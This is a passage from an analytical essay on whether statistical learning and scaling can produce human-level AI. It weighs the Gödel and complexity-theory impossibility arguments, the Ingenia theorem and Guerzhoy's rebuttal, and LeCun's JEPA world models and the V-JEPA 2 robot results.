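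This is partly a disagreement about words, but it weakens the distinction between selecting and generating. The list that left out the burst main had only two entries, but a network with hundreds of billions of weights can represent more patterns than anyone could list. Training picks one of them, which seems rather like guessing from effectively infinite possibilities.

Even if training were pure induction, the trained network would not necessarily be limited to induction. Training sets the weights, and reasoning is the computation the network then performs with them.

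A single unit is enough to show the difference. As before, it replaces a negative total with zero. Its first input is 1 if rain always wets the pavement and 0 if it doesn't. Its second input is 1 if the pavement is wet and 0 if it is dry. The weights on these inputs are 1 and −1, respectively.

| Rain always wets the pavement | Pavement is wet | Total | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
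| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 |

The output is 1 only if rain always wets the pavement and the pavement is dry. The woman deduced from these two premises that it had not rained. Training could have found these weights by correcting errors on the four cases in the table. Fitting weights to examples can therefore produce a procedure that carries out a deduction.

The four examples in this toy problem cover every possible case. In a realistic problem, most cases never appear in the data, and training might produce a model that works only for the ones that do. But the toy problem shows that a system that learned by induction doesn't necessarily reason by induction.

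Abduction takes more steps. The reasoner proposes some explanations, works out what to expect if each were true, drops those that don't fit the evidence, and compares the rest. A model that writes out its reasoning can go through these steps in text. Whether it proposes good explanations is a separate, empirical question.

Evolution is the best-known evidence that a process without foresight can produce reasoning about new situations. Natural selection keeps whichever variants left more descendants, so it depends on past success at least as heavily as any training run does. Yet it produced humans, who can form hypotheses about things none of their ancestors encountered. The comparison is limited because evolution selected bodies that survived in a physical world over hundreds of millions of years, while pretraining selects weights that predict text. Evolution therefore leaves open whether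 pretraining also produces this kind of reasoning.

Researchers have found learned procedures inside language models. A commenter on Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026) points to induction heads, small circuits that find an earlier appearance of the current token and copy the token that followed it. An induction head applies this rule even to two tokens the model has never seen together.

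Pretraining is also only the first stage of training. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) accepts that language models are next-token predictors, but argues that this doesn't determine what the finished model can do, since later training changes which tokens it predicts. Floridi and colleagues reply that even GPT-5.1, which has a hidden scratchpad for reasoning, still completes text one token at a time. That is true, but it describes the form of the output, and a mathematician also types a proof one character at a time.

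Floridi and colleagues also say that OpenAI added nothing extraordinary to each new GPT model except scale and broader data. This leaves out reinforcement learning, which makes a model's probabilities reflect what has worked as well as what people have written. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) concludes that reasoning models are no longer mere parrots because they gain information from their own output, though not in the way people do.

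### Learning what nobody can program

An Independent Institute review of Larson's book reduces his case to a short argument: human-level intelligence requires abduction, nobody knows how to program abduction, and therefore computers don't have human-level intelligence. The reviewer objects that Larson shows only that programming abduction would be hard, and suggests that "Don't" would be more accurate than "Can't" in the book's subtitle, *Why Computers Can't Think the Way We Do*.

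The short argument also assumes that programming is the only way to give a computer an ability, since otherwise "no one knows how to program it" wouldn't matter. Deep learning is useful mainly because it can produce abilities that no one knows how to program. For example, no one can write down rules that reliably tell a cat from a dog in a photograph, but networks learn to do it from examples.

Larson's point is still somewhat useful as a warning. Without a theory of abduction, it is hard to predict whether training will produce it, or to tell whether it has. *Wiring the 'Why'* (2026), a survey of research on abduction in language models, found no widely adopted way to define or measure it. It concluded that abductive reasoning in these models is at an early stage. Existing tests mostly do not separate coming up with hypotheses from choosing between them, and they do not yet support confident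 claims either way.

### The exchange in *Nature*

In February 2026, the debate over what may be happening inside these systems turned to whether it matters. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argued in the *Nature* article *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* that language models are already generally intelligent. The four work in philosophy, computer science and linguistics.

They compare a model with one person, and nobody is perfect or an expert in everything. They think general intelligence requires breadth across fields such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, plus real depth within them. According to UC San Diego's Erika Johnson, they consider three levels of evidence: ordinary literacy and conversation, expert performance such as olympiad gold medals, and revolutionary discovery. They think the best models have reached the first two, and few people ever reach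 the third. In one Turing test, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, more often than they did the actual humans.

In the essay, Chen and colleagues also argue that we should judge machines by the same standard as people. We credit other people with understanding because of how they talk and solve problems, without looking inside their heads. A commenter on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes them as saying that having a model of the world requires only the ability to predict what would happen if circumstances differed.

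They also reject the view that language models are "stochastic parrots", a phrase Emily Bender and colleagues introduced in 2021 for systems that string words together by probability without understanding them. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) tests this view with invented languages. It defines the strong form of the view as the claim that word statistics and surface patterns ultimately explain everything a model does. Chen and colleagues complain that sceptics keep predicting models will fail at tasks just beyond their most recent achievements.

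Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Gary Marcus answered in the same journal that statistical approximation is not general intelligence. Marcus published a longer version as *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*. The three accuse Chen and colleagues of lowering the standard for general intelligence. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's widely cited 2007 definition concerns an agent's ability to achieve goals across a broad range of environments, which fixed tests measure poorly. Developers also train models on the tests themselves, or on very similar material.

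They also cite the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI would raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years, which they find hard to square with general intelligence. This is fairly weak evidence, because it is a forecast and firms can be slow to use a capable system. Marcus and his co-authors say AI solved some open Erdős problems by quickly searching and recombining known techniques, and that some of these problems had stayed open because they were obscure. But Todd recorded in his scoring of forecasts that AI had solved a major open problem by September 2026, and obscurity would not explain that.

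Their objection to judging by behaviour, that very different processes can produce the same output, is better. In a 1964 experiment, pigeons learned to tell photographs with people in them from photographs without, and could do so even with photographs they had never seen. Few people would credit the pigeons with flexible general reasoning.

Marcus and his co-authors describe a comparison in which language models often agreed with human raters about how reliable a news source was. That agreement hid a difference in how they handled harder cases. When the evidence was thin or mixed, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models tended to give a firm answer anyway.

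The philosopher Tim Maudlin argues at Daily Nous that good output cannot by itself prove intelligence. A big enough look-up table, with a stored reply for every possible input, could pass any typed test, but nobody would call it intelligent.

This is right as a conceptual point, but it is less useful for understanding real models, because a look-up table could not fit inside one. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000^20, or about 10^94, possible inputs of just 20 tokens, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A model with hundreds of billions of weights must be using something vastly more compact than a table. That more compact method may be a large collection of shallow tricks or something better.

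Chen and colleagues' argument is weaker on learning. Once training ends, a model learns nothing lasting from its work. If general intelligence includes being able to learn new tasks, this is a limitation however well the model performs the tasks it can already do.

### What success at a task can show

A neural network can do a task well without showing us what the task consists of or how people do it. When neural networks overtook rule-based programs at translation, some enthusiasts wrongly took this as proof that human language does not run on symbolic rules. Neural networks also write good Python, a programming language whose designers gave it a formal grammar, so a network's success with a language does not prove that the language lacks symbolic rules.

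A network trained on statistics may still have learned rules, just as Python has rules even though such a network can write it. To write valid code it has never seen before, the network has to keep track of which brackets are still open, however deeply they are nested, so some part of it must do at least part of what a grammar does.

Critics sometimes go further and break a rule of probability by counting every failure against the machine while treating success as no evidence at all. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a model can reason in general and a 50% chance that it will pass a certain test. If failing would lower the first estimate to 30%, passing must raise it to 70%, because the two results are equally likely and the revised estimates must average 50%.

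The critics may still be right that many passes are weak evidence. If the model was 90% likely to pass, perhaps because developers had trained it on similar questions, a pass raises the figure only to about 52%. The useful tests are those a shallow method would probably fail.

### Unfamiliar cases

Since statistical training could produce real reasoning, the critics' best argument is that in practice it mostly hasn't. Floridi and colleagues give the example of a user who asks why a car might not start on a cold morning. The model's answer lists a weak battery and thick oil as possible causes and selects the battery. A mechanic would say the same, but the model can produce this answer by repeating the most common explanation. The test is harder when a patient has a rare disease or a new combination of symptoms. A person can say that she needs more information, but Floridi and colleagues expect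 the model to give a familiar, wrong diagnosis or invent a syndrome. They call this tendency to explain everything "over-abduction".

There is good reason to expect this weakness from pretraining. Suppose a shortcut works except in one case in 1,000, where it gives the right answer a probability of only 1%. The loss on that case is 4.61, but it adds only 0.0046 to the average over all 1,000 cases, so replacing the shortcut with a method that always works would barely reduce the average loss. Larson's worry about exceptions is more convincing in this form because it doesn't assume there is anything induction can't do.

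It also suggests a remedy. Gwern argued that larger models do pick up such tiny gains, and that those gains come from reasoning. Developers can also train on exceptions deliberately, or use reinforcement learning on long tasks in which one wrong step means no reward. Both methods increase the penalty for a rare mistake, but neither helps much with an exception that nobody has thought of.

Floridi and colleagues also argue that a language model generates explanations without testing them against reality. They mention that developers can add search engines and verification software, but say that needing such additions "only proves the point". Their argument is fair for a model on its own. But if scaling includes tools and a harness, as its supporters now assume, the system can check its explanations against something outside the text, for example by proposing a cause for a software fault, running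 the code and revising its guess.

Felin and Holweg (2024) extend the objection beyond everyday cases to ideas that go against the available data, using the history of heavier-than-air flight as their example. Before anyone had achieved powered flight, a learner that only matched its beliefs to the record would have doubted it was possible. The people who believed in it had a theory about what caused flight, and they used that theory to choose experiments that produced new data.

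This does describe something that prediction from a fixed body of text leaves out. But the record was less one-sided than the example suggests, since birds are heavier than air and can fly. Very few people have done what the Wright brothers did, so a machine could fall well short of them and still reason as well as most people.

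## The case that computation or learning from data cannot reproduce human thought

Larson leaves open the possibility that some future program could reason as people do. Other critics say that no program could, or that none could learn to do so from data, and one group says it has a mathematical proof.

The simplest version of this view is that a mind can't be made from arithmetic on a chip. Atilgan (2025), in *The Biological Prerequisite for Artificial General Intelligence*, argues that probabilistic computation can't produce AGI, whatever the model's size, design or budget. A chip only multiplies, adds and compares, which gives the argument some intuitive appeal, but mathematicians have found that such simple steps can achieve a great deal in combination.

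### What simple arithmetic can do

In 1936 Alan Turing described an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape by following a fixed table of instructions. He showed that one such machine, called a universal machine, can do the work of all the others. In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2024), the computer scientist and philosopher William Rapaport explains that another machine's instructions go onto the tape as data, and the universal machine fetches and executes them. An ordinary computer is a universal machine with limited memory. With enough memory and time, it can run any algorithm, including any that a brain runs.

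A second result concerns neural networks. Suppose f is a continuous function, one without sudden jumps, on a bounded region. For any margin of error ε, however small, there is a network with a single hidden layer that satisfies

|f(x) − Σ a_k σ(w_k · x + b_k)| < ε

for every input x in the region. Each term in the sum is one unit, with weights w_k, an added constant b_k and a non-linear step σ, and the number a_k scales its output. *Deep nets for local manifold learning* (2016) credits Funahashi with an early proof for certain kinds of σ, and notes that a good approximation may take a large number of units, which makes training harder.

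For example, a network can approximate x² between 0 and 1 using units that replace negative totals with zero. Each unit's output is flat up to some point and then rises in a straight line. Ten units, with bends at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9, can add up to ten connected straight pieces that meet the curve at every multiple of 0.1. The largest gap between these pieces and the curve is 0.0025. With 100 units, it is 0.000025.

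The theorem guarantees nothing outside the region. Past x = 1, the ten-unit chain's output continues in a straight line, so at x = 2 it is 2.9 instead of 4. Even inside the region, the number of units needed can become impractically large. Dividing one input's range into ten intervals makes ten pieces, but doing this for each of 20 inputs makes 10^20.

Polynomials can also approximate any continuous function on a bounded region, but nobody expects a sufficiently long polynomial to become a general intelligence. The universal approximation theorem therefore answers the objection that neural networks cannot represent the necessary functions, but it gives little reason to think they will reach general intelligence.

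Bui (2025), in *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks*, says that the theorem addresses the wrong level of abstraction. Bui sees neural networks as static function approximators that can't reorganise themselves and so will fall short at any scale. A network with frozen weights is indeed a fixed function from input to output, but a laptop's processor is fixed too, and it runs every program on the laptop. Similarly, a model that writes notes and reads them back can do things that a single pass through its layers can't.

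Some models are too simple to reproduce human thought. An n-gram model predicts the next word by counting which words have followed the last few, and with a fixed window it can't add two whole numbers of arbitrary length. In *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (2026), Michael Guerzhoy, who teaches at the University of Toronto, reads the "stochastic parrots" argument as a comparison of language models with n-grams. He sorts sceptical arguments by the kind of limit they would need. A task might not be a computation at all, or it might be impossible for any computer, possible but far too slow, impossible to learn from a feasible amount of data, or beyond what the network can represent. He finds that a surprising number of the arguments are really about learning. LeCun's claim that language models lack world models is an example, since a large enough network could presumably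 represent a world model if training could find it.

Even if some network could reproduce human thought, training might not find it. The approximation theorem shows that good weights exist but doesn't provide a way to find them. *Computability of Optimizers* (2023) proves that even for one kind of shallow network, no algorithm can always find the weights that minimise the error. *The mathematics of adversarial attacks in AI* (2021) argues that some networks provably exist although no algorithm can compute them. It also argues that training can produce unstable networks, whose answers change after a tiny change in the input, even where stable and accurate ones exist.

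The first of these results matters less than it may seem, because developers don't need the best possible weights. Nobody thinks training found the best weights for Chinchilla, but it still did well on exams. Instability is a more practical worry, though people also make mistakes that a slight change of wording would have prevented.

If a computer can run any algorithm, the strong claim about material holds only if human thought includes something no algorithm can do, or is too intricate for anyone ever to model well enough. The philosopher John Searle argued in 1980 that a simulated mind would no more understand anything than a simulated rainstorm would leave us drenched. He may be right about understanding or consciousness, but AGI is a matter of ability, and a simulation can reproduce an ability, as when a simulated calculator gives real answers.

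### The argument from Gödel's theorem

The best-known argument that thought is not computable starts from a theorem that Kurt Gödel published in 1931. For any system of axioms and mechanical rules of proof that is strong enough for basic arithmetic, Gödel showed how to construct a statement about numbers, usually called G, that is true exactly when the system can't prove it. If the system is consistent, meaning that it never proves a contradiction, then it can't prove G, so G is true.

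The philosopher John Lucas applied this to the mind in 1961, and the physicist Roger Penrose later did the same. Suppose that a mathematician's reasoning is equivalent to some program. The program follows mechanical rules, so there is a G that it can't prove. But the mathematician can see that G is true, so her reasoning is not equivalent to the program. The same argument applies to any other program, so no program can match her.

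The usual reply is that people can't be certain their own reasoning is sound, an argument that *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2025) traces back to Turing. The mathematician can prove only that if the system is consistent, then G is true, and the system can prove that too. To conclude that G is true, she has to know that the system is consistent. By assumption, the system describes all of her mathematical reasoning, so she has to know that she will never contradict herself. She can't be certain of that, since even good mathematicians have published proofs that turned out to be wrong.

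The reply works, and the argument has another problem when applied to deep learning. Gödel's theorem restricts only consistent systems. Language models make mistakes and sometimes contradict themselves, so the theorem doesn't prevent one from asserting its own G.

Penrose thinks the mind is part of the physical world. Guerzhoy notes that Penrose suggests thought may be a computational process in some sense, but not one a Turing machine could carry out. For this to be true, the brain would have to depend on physics that no computer can simulate, and nobody has found any.

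Panigrahy and Sharan use Gödel's method to prove the narrower claim that no system can be accurate, trusted and able to reason at a human level all at once. They call a system accurate if it never gives a wrong answer, although it may answer "don't know", and trusted if people assume it is accurate. It reasons at a human level if it can solve every problem for which a human has a provable solution.

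The proof uses a program that takes as inputs another program, P, and a record of the AI system examining P. If the record is genuine and ends with the AI concluding that P always stops, the new program runs P on the same two inputs and then gives a different output from P's. Otherwise it stops immediately. If the AI is accurate, the new program must always stop, because it only runs programs that the AI has correctly judged to stop. Now suppose the AI concluded that the new program always stops. Given itself and the record of that examination as inputs, the new program would have to give an output different from its own, which is impossible. So the AI can never conclude that the new program always stops, but anyone who trusts the AI to be accurate can prove in a few lines that it does.

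This limit is real, but it doesn't give people an advantage over machines, because a second AI that assumed the first was accurate could give the same short proof. Panigrahy and Sharan say they are not trying to separate human reasoning from AI in general. Their standard for human-level reasoning is also higher than any individual could meet, since nobody can solve every problem that somebody else has solved.

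### The argument from complex systems

In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue that human intelligence belongs to a complex dynamic system, the brain and central nervous system, and that no mathematical model of such a system can run adequately on a computer. Their argument does not require thought to be uncomputable in Gödel's sense.

In Rapaport's account, they hold that the only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the human neurocognitive system in software. An emulation requires a mathematical model that predicts what the system will do. They argue that complex systems cannot be predicted, because such a system's behaviour depends on much more than the last step or two, and because averaging over time or over many cases discards information that matters.

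Conversation illustrates Landgrebe and Smith's argument. A remark may refer to something said an hour earlier, or to a quarrel from last year, and the average of a million other conversations may not help answer it. They conclude that for language "there is no distribution from which one could sample adequate training material".

One of Rapaport's two main objections is that Landgrebe and Smith claim a mathematical impossibility without proving it. At crucial points they write that complex systems defy any "known" type of model or any "existing" form of mathematics, which leaves open the possibility that someone will invent a type that works. Some of the experts on complex systems they cite disagree with them and call such systems "algorithmic".

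Rapaport also objects that AGI doesn't require a perfect emulation of a brain. There is no generic brain to copy, and human intelligence covers a range, so a machine only has to fall somewhere within it. Landgrebe and Smith say that self-driving cars need the reliability of a mathematical proof, but people drive without it, and Rapaport suggests comparing people and self-driving cars by their total number of serious accidents. People also hold conversations without a model that predicts what the other person will say, so it is unclear why a machine would need one.

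A model can behave like a system without predicting exactly what that system will do. Meteorologists can't say whether it will rain in a particular town two months from now, yet their models produce storms and dry spells that behave much like real ones. Similarly, an AGI would have to hold a sensible conversation, but it wouldn't have to predict exactly what a particular person would have said.

Landgrebe and Smith also say that mastery of language is necessary and sufficient for AGI, which makes their argument unusually easy to test. GPT-4.5's success in the Turing test is far more than one would expect if there were nothing in language to learn from, though someone could deny that it amounts to mastery.

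### Tacit knowledge and having a body

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued in his 1972 book *What Computers Can't Do* that a program made of explicit facts and rules would always leave out most of people's everyday understanding. Much of what people know is tacit, meaning that they can use it but can't put it into words. A cyclist, for example, can't state the rules for staying upright, and hearing them wouldn't teach a beginner to ride. Dreyfus thought that everyday understanding was also tacit, and that people acquire it by having a body, growing up and taking part in a culture.

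He was largely right about the programs of his time. But his argument about rules doesn't apply to deep learning, which produces something like tacit knowledge, in the form of skills that nobody can put into words.

In *Why General Artificial Intelligence Will Not Be Realized* (2020), the Norwegian philosopher of science Ragnar Fjelland tried to defend Dreyfus's argument against the reply that deep learning had made it obsolete. He answered that computers still are not "in the world" because they have no childhood, no body and no part in any human practice. Success in a closed world such as the game of Go is therefore little evidence of whether they could cope with ours.

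This is a reasonable doubt about systems that learn only from text. It is much weaker as an argument that AGI is impossible in principle, because engineers can give a computer cameras, arms and years of experience. Fjelland would need to show that no such machine could ever be in the world in the sense his argument requires. How much a body contributes to intellectual work is also an empirical question, and people with very limited movement can be excellent physicists.

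The philosopher Jerry Fodor raised a related difficulty, the frame problem, which is how to work out what an event changes and what stays the same. If someone carries a cup of tea into the next room, the tea moves too, but the walls stay the same colour. A reasoner that had to check every belief after every event would never finish. Guerzhoy classes this as an argument that thought may be computable but far too slow to compute. He notes that the frame problem is intractable in general, but nobody claims that people always solve it exactly. A machine could presumably use the same sort of shortcuts as people.

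### The Ingenia theorem

Iris van Rooij, a cognitive scientist at Radboud University in the Netherlands, and five co-authors accept in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024) that thought is a form of computation. They therefore agree that a program that behaves like a person is possible in principle, but they say they have proved that finding one by machine learning would take an astronomical amount of time and data.

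They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, working under ideal conditions. Ingenia has data on human behaviour with no errors or bias, can draw as many samples as time allows, and can use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented. They call the engineer's task AI-by-Learning.

In the formal version, a situation s is a string of up to n binary digits, and a behaviour is a string of some fixed length. D is the distribution of situations and the behaviours that people show in them. B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the set of those that a person might show in situation s. Given samples from D and a size limit K, Ingenia has to find a program no longer than K for an algorithm A. With probability at least δ(n), the algorithm must satisfy

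Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n).

The left-hand side is the probability that A does something human-like in a randomly drawn situation. The fraction on the right is the success rate of random guessing, and ε(n) is the margin by which A must beat it. Both ε(n) and δ(n), the probability that training works, can be very small, provided they don't shrink faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n.

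Suppose that a behaviour is ten binary digits long, which allows 1,024 behaviours, and that eight of them are human-like in any given situation. Random guessing then succeeds 0.78% of the time. If n is 100 and the margin is 1/n², Ingenia's program has to succeed at least 0.79% of the time. The bar is deliberately this low so that proving even a terrible imitation of a person to be out of reach would also rule out a good one.

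"Out of reach" here means intractable. A problem is tractable if some method can solve it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size, n. When n is 100, a method that takes n² steps needs only 10,000. A method that takes 2^n steps needs about 10^30, which would take a machine doing 10^18 steps a second about 40,000 years.

To show that AI-by-Learning is intractable, the authors use a puzzle they call Perfect-vs-Chance. The puzzle supplies samples from some distribution, each consisting of n binary digits and an answer of 0 or 1. It also supplies a size limit k and a promise that one of two things is true:

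- Some efficient program no longer than k always gives the right answer.
- No program of that length is right with probability greater than 1/2 + 1/2^(n^(1−c)), where c is a constant between 0 and 1.

The task is to tell which case holds. Shuichi Hirahara, in *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP*, had proved that this is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. It is NP-hard even though the extra term in the second case is tiny (about 10^−30 if n is 10,000 and c is 0.5), which makes the cases seem easy to tell apart. Most computer scientists believe NP-hard problems have no fast general solution, although nobody has proved it.

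The proof then goes by contradiction:

1. Suppose that some fast learning method, M, solves AI-by-Learning.
2. Take any Perfect-vs-Chance puzzle and let M learn from its samples, treating the strings as situations and the answers as behaviours.
3. Test the program that M produces on fresh samples. Repeat this many times and keep the best program.
4. If the best program clearly beats chance, answer that a perfect program exists. If not, answer that none does.

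This procedure would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly. Since that is impossible on the usual assumption, M can't exist.

van Rooij and colleagues draw large conclusions from this. They call any AI that anyone builds in the next few decades a "decoy", which may look human-like in loose tests but will go wrong in exponentially many situations. They extend the result to broad abilities such as language and reasoning, and say that building a mind piece by piece would not help, because putting the pieces together would be intractable too. Claims that AGI is inevitable are therefore false, in their view.

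### Where the proof fails

Guerzhoy (2024) argues in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* that the second step is flawed because the proof assumes a method that can learn human behaviour and then gives it something else to learn.

| In AI-by-Learning | In the proof |
|---|---|
| Situations that people face | Strings of n binary digits |
| Human behaviours | 0 or 1 |
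| Size limit K | Size limit k |
| Distribution of human behaviour | Any distribution a fast process can sample from |

A method that works on human behaviour may fail completely on the puzzle's data, in which case it would not help solve Perfect-vs-Chance and the contradiction would disappear. The appendix to the original paper avoids this by requiring M to learn "regardless of the distribution". The proof can then work, but Ingenia must now learn almost any pattern. Some patterns are too hard to learn, a standard result that Guerzhoy traces to work by Leslie Valiant in 1984.

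Guerzhoy points out that nothing in the proof depends on the data being about people. The same reasoning would therefore "prove" that no network can learn to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a large labelled collection. Networks have done so since 2012. The reasoning would also imply that it is intractable to learn the trivial task of telling whether a picture's average brightness is above or below 128 on a scale of 0 to 255.

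He compares the mistake to one about satisfiability problems, where the task is to decide whether some choice of true and false for a set of variables can meet a list of conditions, such as "a or b or c". The general problem is NP-hard, but it becomes easy if every condition has only two parts. If the condition is "a or b" and a is set to false, b must be true, which may force the value of another variable, and so on until everything fits or a contradiction appears. With a third part, setting a to false still leaves a choice, and the choices multiply. So the fact that satisfiability is hard in general doesn't show that a particular satisfiability problem is hard. Likewise, a proof that learning is hard in general doesn't show that learning human behaviour is hard.

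*10 quick takes about AGI* holds that complexity theory has no practical bearing on the limits of AI, because its results mainly concern fully general solutions as problems grow. This is too strong, since the security of online banking depends on some problems being hard in practice. But unlike the problems cryptographers choose for that purpose, human behaviour was not designed to be unlearnable.

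Human behaviour has a lot of structure. Chess players, for instance, mostly make legal moves. Natural images also have regularities at every scale. A learning method can use such structure through its inductive bias, which is its preference for some patterns over others. No method does better than another when averaged over every conceivable problem, but convolutional networks do well on photographs because their design suits photographs. Guerzhoy accepts that a good inductive bias for AGI might never be found, but he argues that nobody has proved it won't be.

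In the puzzles in Hirahara's paper, a perfect program, when one exists, computes a very simple rule, which adds up certain binary digits and checks whether the total is odd or even. Hirahara points out that finding a rule that fits is easy with the school method for solving simultaneous equations. The hard part is deciding whether a sufficiently short program can express it.

Such a rule takes only about n bits to write down, one for each digit of the input to say whether it counts. If the size limit were comfortably above n, any rule that fitted would do, and the puzzle would be easy. So the puzzle is hard only when the whole program has to be shorter than roughly the description of a single situation. Real models are far larger than that. A million tokens of text take about 16 million bits, while 200 billion weights at 16 bits each take 3.2 trillion.

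This theorem therefore has little to do with how large networks learn, though learning may still be hard for large programs. Hirahara notes that there is evidence from cryptography that some functions are hard to learn even without a tight limit on size, but proving NP-hardness for that case remains an open problem.

The conclusion that present systems fail Ingenia's test also looks wrong. The test can be applied to text by treating a passage as the situation and the next token its human author wrote as the behaviour. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, random guessing is right 0.002% of the time. The scaling law implies that Chinchilla gives the right token a geometric-mean probability of about 13.9%, almost 7,000 times as high. A fair reply is that written text covers only some human situations, and that the theorem concerns what happens as situations grow more complex. But the test requires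 only a tiny margin over chance, and the model easily exceeds it on this large sample of human behaviour.

### What remains unproved

One could try to repair the proof by finding a part of human behaviour that is unlearnable. People can follow algorithms, including ones that scramble a message so thoroughly that nobody can work backwards from the result. If human behaviour contained enough of this, part of it would be unlearnable.

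Guerzhoy raises several objections. People have limited working memory, so they usually carry out long procedures with pen and paper, and data that included the written steps might be much easier to learn from. Leaving the steps out may make the task unnatural. A machine can't learn to predict messages encrypted with a secret random key, for example, but neither can a human observer, so this failure wouldn't show that the machine lacked general intelligence. And if the training data contained computer code for the procedures that people follow, a model could learn the code.

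Van Rooij and her colleagues don't seem to have answered these objections directly. Guerzhoy's rebuttal appeared in 2026 in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, which had also published the theorem. In *Combining Psychology with Artificial Intelligence*, a review of how psychologists use AI, van Rooij and Guest repeat the result without mentioning Guerzhoy, and write that "sooner will the sun die out than that we will create AGI".

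Their review also argues, independently of the theorem, that a machine that predicts what people do is not automatically a theory of how people think. People could predict the tides from tables long before anyone could explain them. This is a good reason for psychologists to be careful with language models, but it gives us no reason to think that a machine can't do what people do.

Guerzhoy adds an argument from evolution against claims that producing human-level language is intractable. Physical processes on Earth produced creatures that use language. If producing them were intractable, either an exponentially unlikely event happened, or the widespread belief that NP-hard problems have no fast solution is wrong. He finds the second easier to accept.

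The argument is stronger against a general claim that intelligence is too hard to produce than against AI-by-Learning. Unlike Ingenia, evolution didn't have to match a set of behaviours fixed in advance, but neither do AI developers. A chess program can beat every human without playing like one, and a machine could do people's intellectual work while behaving quite differently from them.

Guerzhoy agrees with van Rooij and her colleagues that nobody has shown AGI to be inevitable. Proving that learning from data will or won't produce AGI would require a mathematical description of human behaviour, or at least of human ability, and no one has come close to writing one. He thinks that if anyone builds a system with human-level language, they will do so before anyone proves it possible.

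## The case that a different way of learning is needed

Some of the best-known critics of scaling are sure that machines can reach human level. In LeCun and Manyika's *Learning Abstractions* (2026), Yann LeCun says he has "no question" that machines will one day match people in every domain, but he thinks this will take a few conceptual breakthroughs. Richard Sutton, Ilya Sutskever and Steven Byrnes, a researcher who studies brain-like AI, also think something is missing. LeCun thinks machines need a model of the world that they can plan with, while Sutton thinks they need to learn from their own experience. Sutskever points to how poorly today's models generalise, and Byrnes to a learning method that the brain uses but nobody has yet found.

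### Predicting only what can be predicted

LeCun accepts that next-token prediction works well for text. There are few enough possible tokens that a model can give each one a probability. A small colour video frame of 256 by 256 pixels contains 196,608 numbers, each with 256 possible values. That allows about 10^473,479 different frames, too many for any model to list a probability for each.

A language model builds a paragraph one token at a time without listing every possible paragraph, so the impossibility of listing every possible video doesn't by itself show that the same method would fail for video. Researchers have tried cutting video into tokens in the same way. LeCun says this doesn't work very well because most of the detail in a video can't be predicted from what came before. A model that has to predict every pixel uses much of its capacity on details such as where each leaf on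 a tree will be. Scientists avoid this problem by leaving out details. For example, they can use the ideal gas law to predict the pressure of a gas without knowing the position and speed of every molecule in it.

LeCun's alternative, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), tries to learn what to leave out. When it includes actions, it trains as follows:

1. An encoder network turns the current video frame into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it.
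2. A predictor network takes that embedding and an action, such as moving a robot arm to the left, and guesses the embedding of the next frame.
3. The encoder turns the real next frame into an embedding as well.
4. Training adjusts the networks to bring the guess closer to the real embedding.

*Flow Policies as Actions of Skill-Level World Models* (2026) writes the quantity that training minimises, averaged over the data, as

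‖P(E(o_k), g(a_k)) − E(o_{k+1})‖² + λR(E).

E is the encoder, P is the predictor, o_k is the observation at step k, and g(a_k) is the action in numerical form. The first term is the squared distance between the guess and the real embedding.

Suppose a ball rolls past a bush on a windy day, and the embedding holds only the ball's position and speed. The current frame's embedding is (3, 1), the predictor outputs (4, 1), and the next frame's embedding is also (4, 1). The error is zero, even though the model did not predict where the leaves would move. A model that predicted pixels would have an error for every leaf it put in the wrong place.

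The encoder could simply turn every frame into (0, 0), which would make the predictor always right but the model useless. Researchers call this collapse. The term R(E) penalises it, and λ sets how heavily. A next-token predictor can't collapse this way because its target is a fixed token in the data, whereas a JEPA helps produce its own target.

LeCun also wants machines to plan by searching for actions that lead to a goal. A language model on its own produces one token after another without this kind of search. He grants that some systems now generate many answers and select the best, but he considers this a very primitive form of search. He thinks machines should search among abstract representations instead of words. This objection is weaker now that systems that search through written reasoning have solved major open problems in mathematics. It is still plausible for physical tasks, where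 every relevant detail is hard to put into words.

Some evidence supports LeCun's view of video. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a survey of world models, describes a study of the internal representations of several video models. The study found that training to predict made those representations useful for choosing actions, but training to reconstruct the image did not.

### What the robots did

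The best-known test of the idea is V-JEPA 2, which Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) built at Meta with LeCun. They first trained an encoder on more than 1 million hours of internet video by hiding parts of each clip and training the model to predict the embeddings of the hidden parts. To prevent collapse, they took the targets from a slowly changing copy of the encoder.

Next they froze the encoder and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of robot arm video and a record of the arm's movements. The training used no labels showing what the task was or whether the robot had succeeded.

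To plan, the system encodes a photograph of the goal as an embedding. It then samples many sequences of movements, predicts the embedding each would lead to, and keeps the sequences whose predictions are closest to the goal's embedding. It samples again near the best ones and repeats this several times. The robot makes the first movement, takes another picture and plans again.

The team ran this on robot arms in two laboratories absent from the training data. In the reaching tests, the arm got to within 4 cm of its target. Meta reported that it picked up unfamiliar objects and put them in the right place 65% to 80% of the time. This is impressive for so little robot data, but each figure comes from only a few trials, and people did part of the planning. For pick-and-place tasks, they supplied two pictures, one of the object in the gripper and one of it near its destination, and the software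 switched to the next picture after a fixed number of steps.

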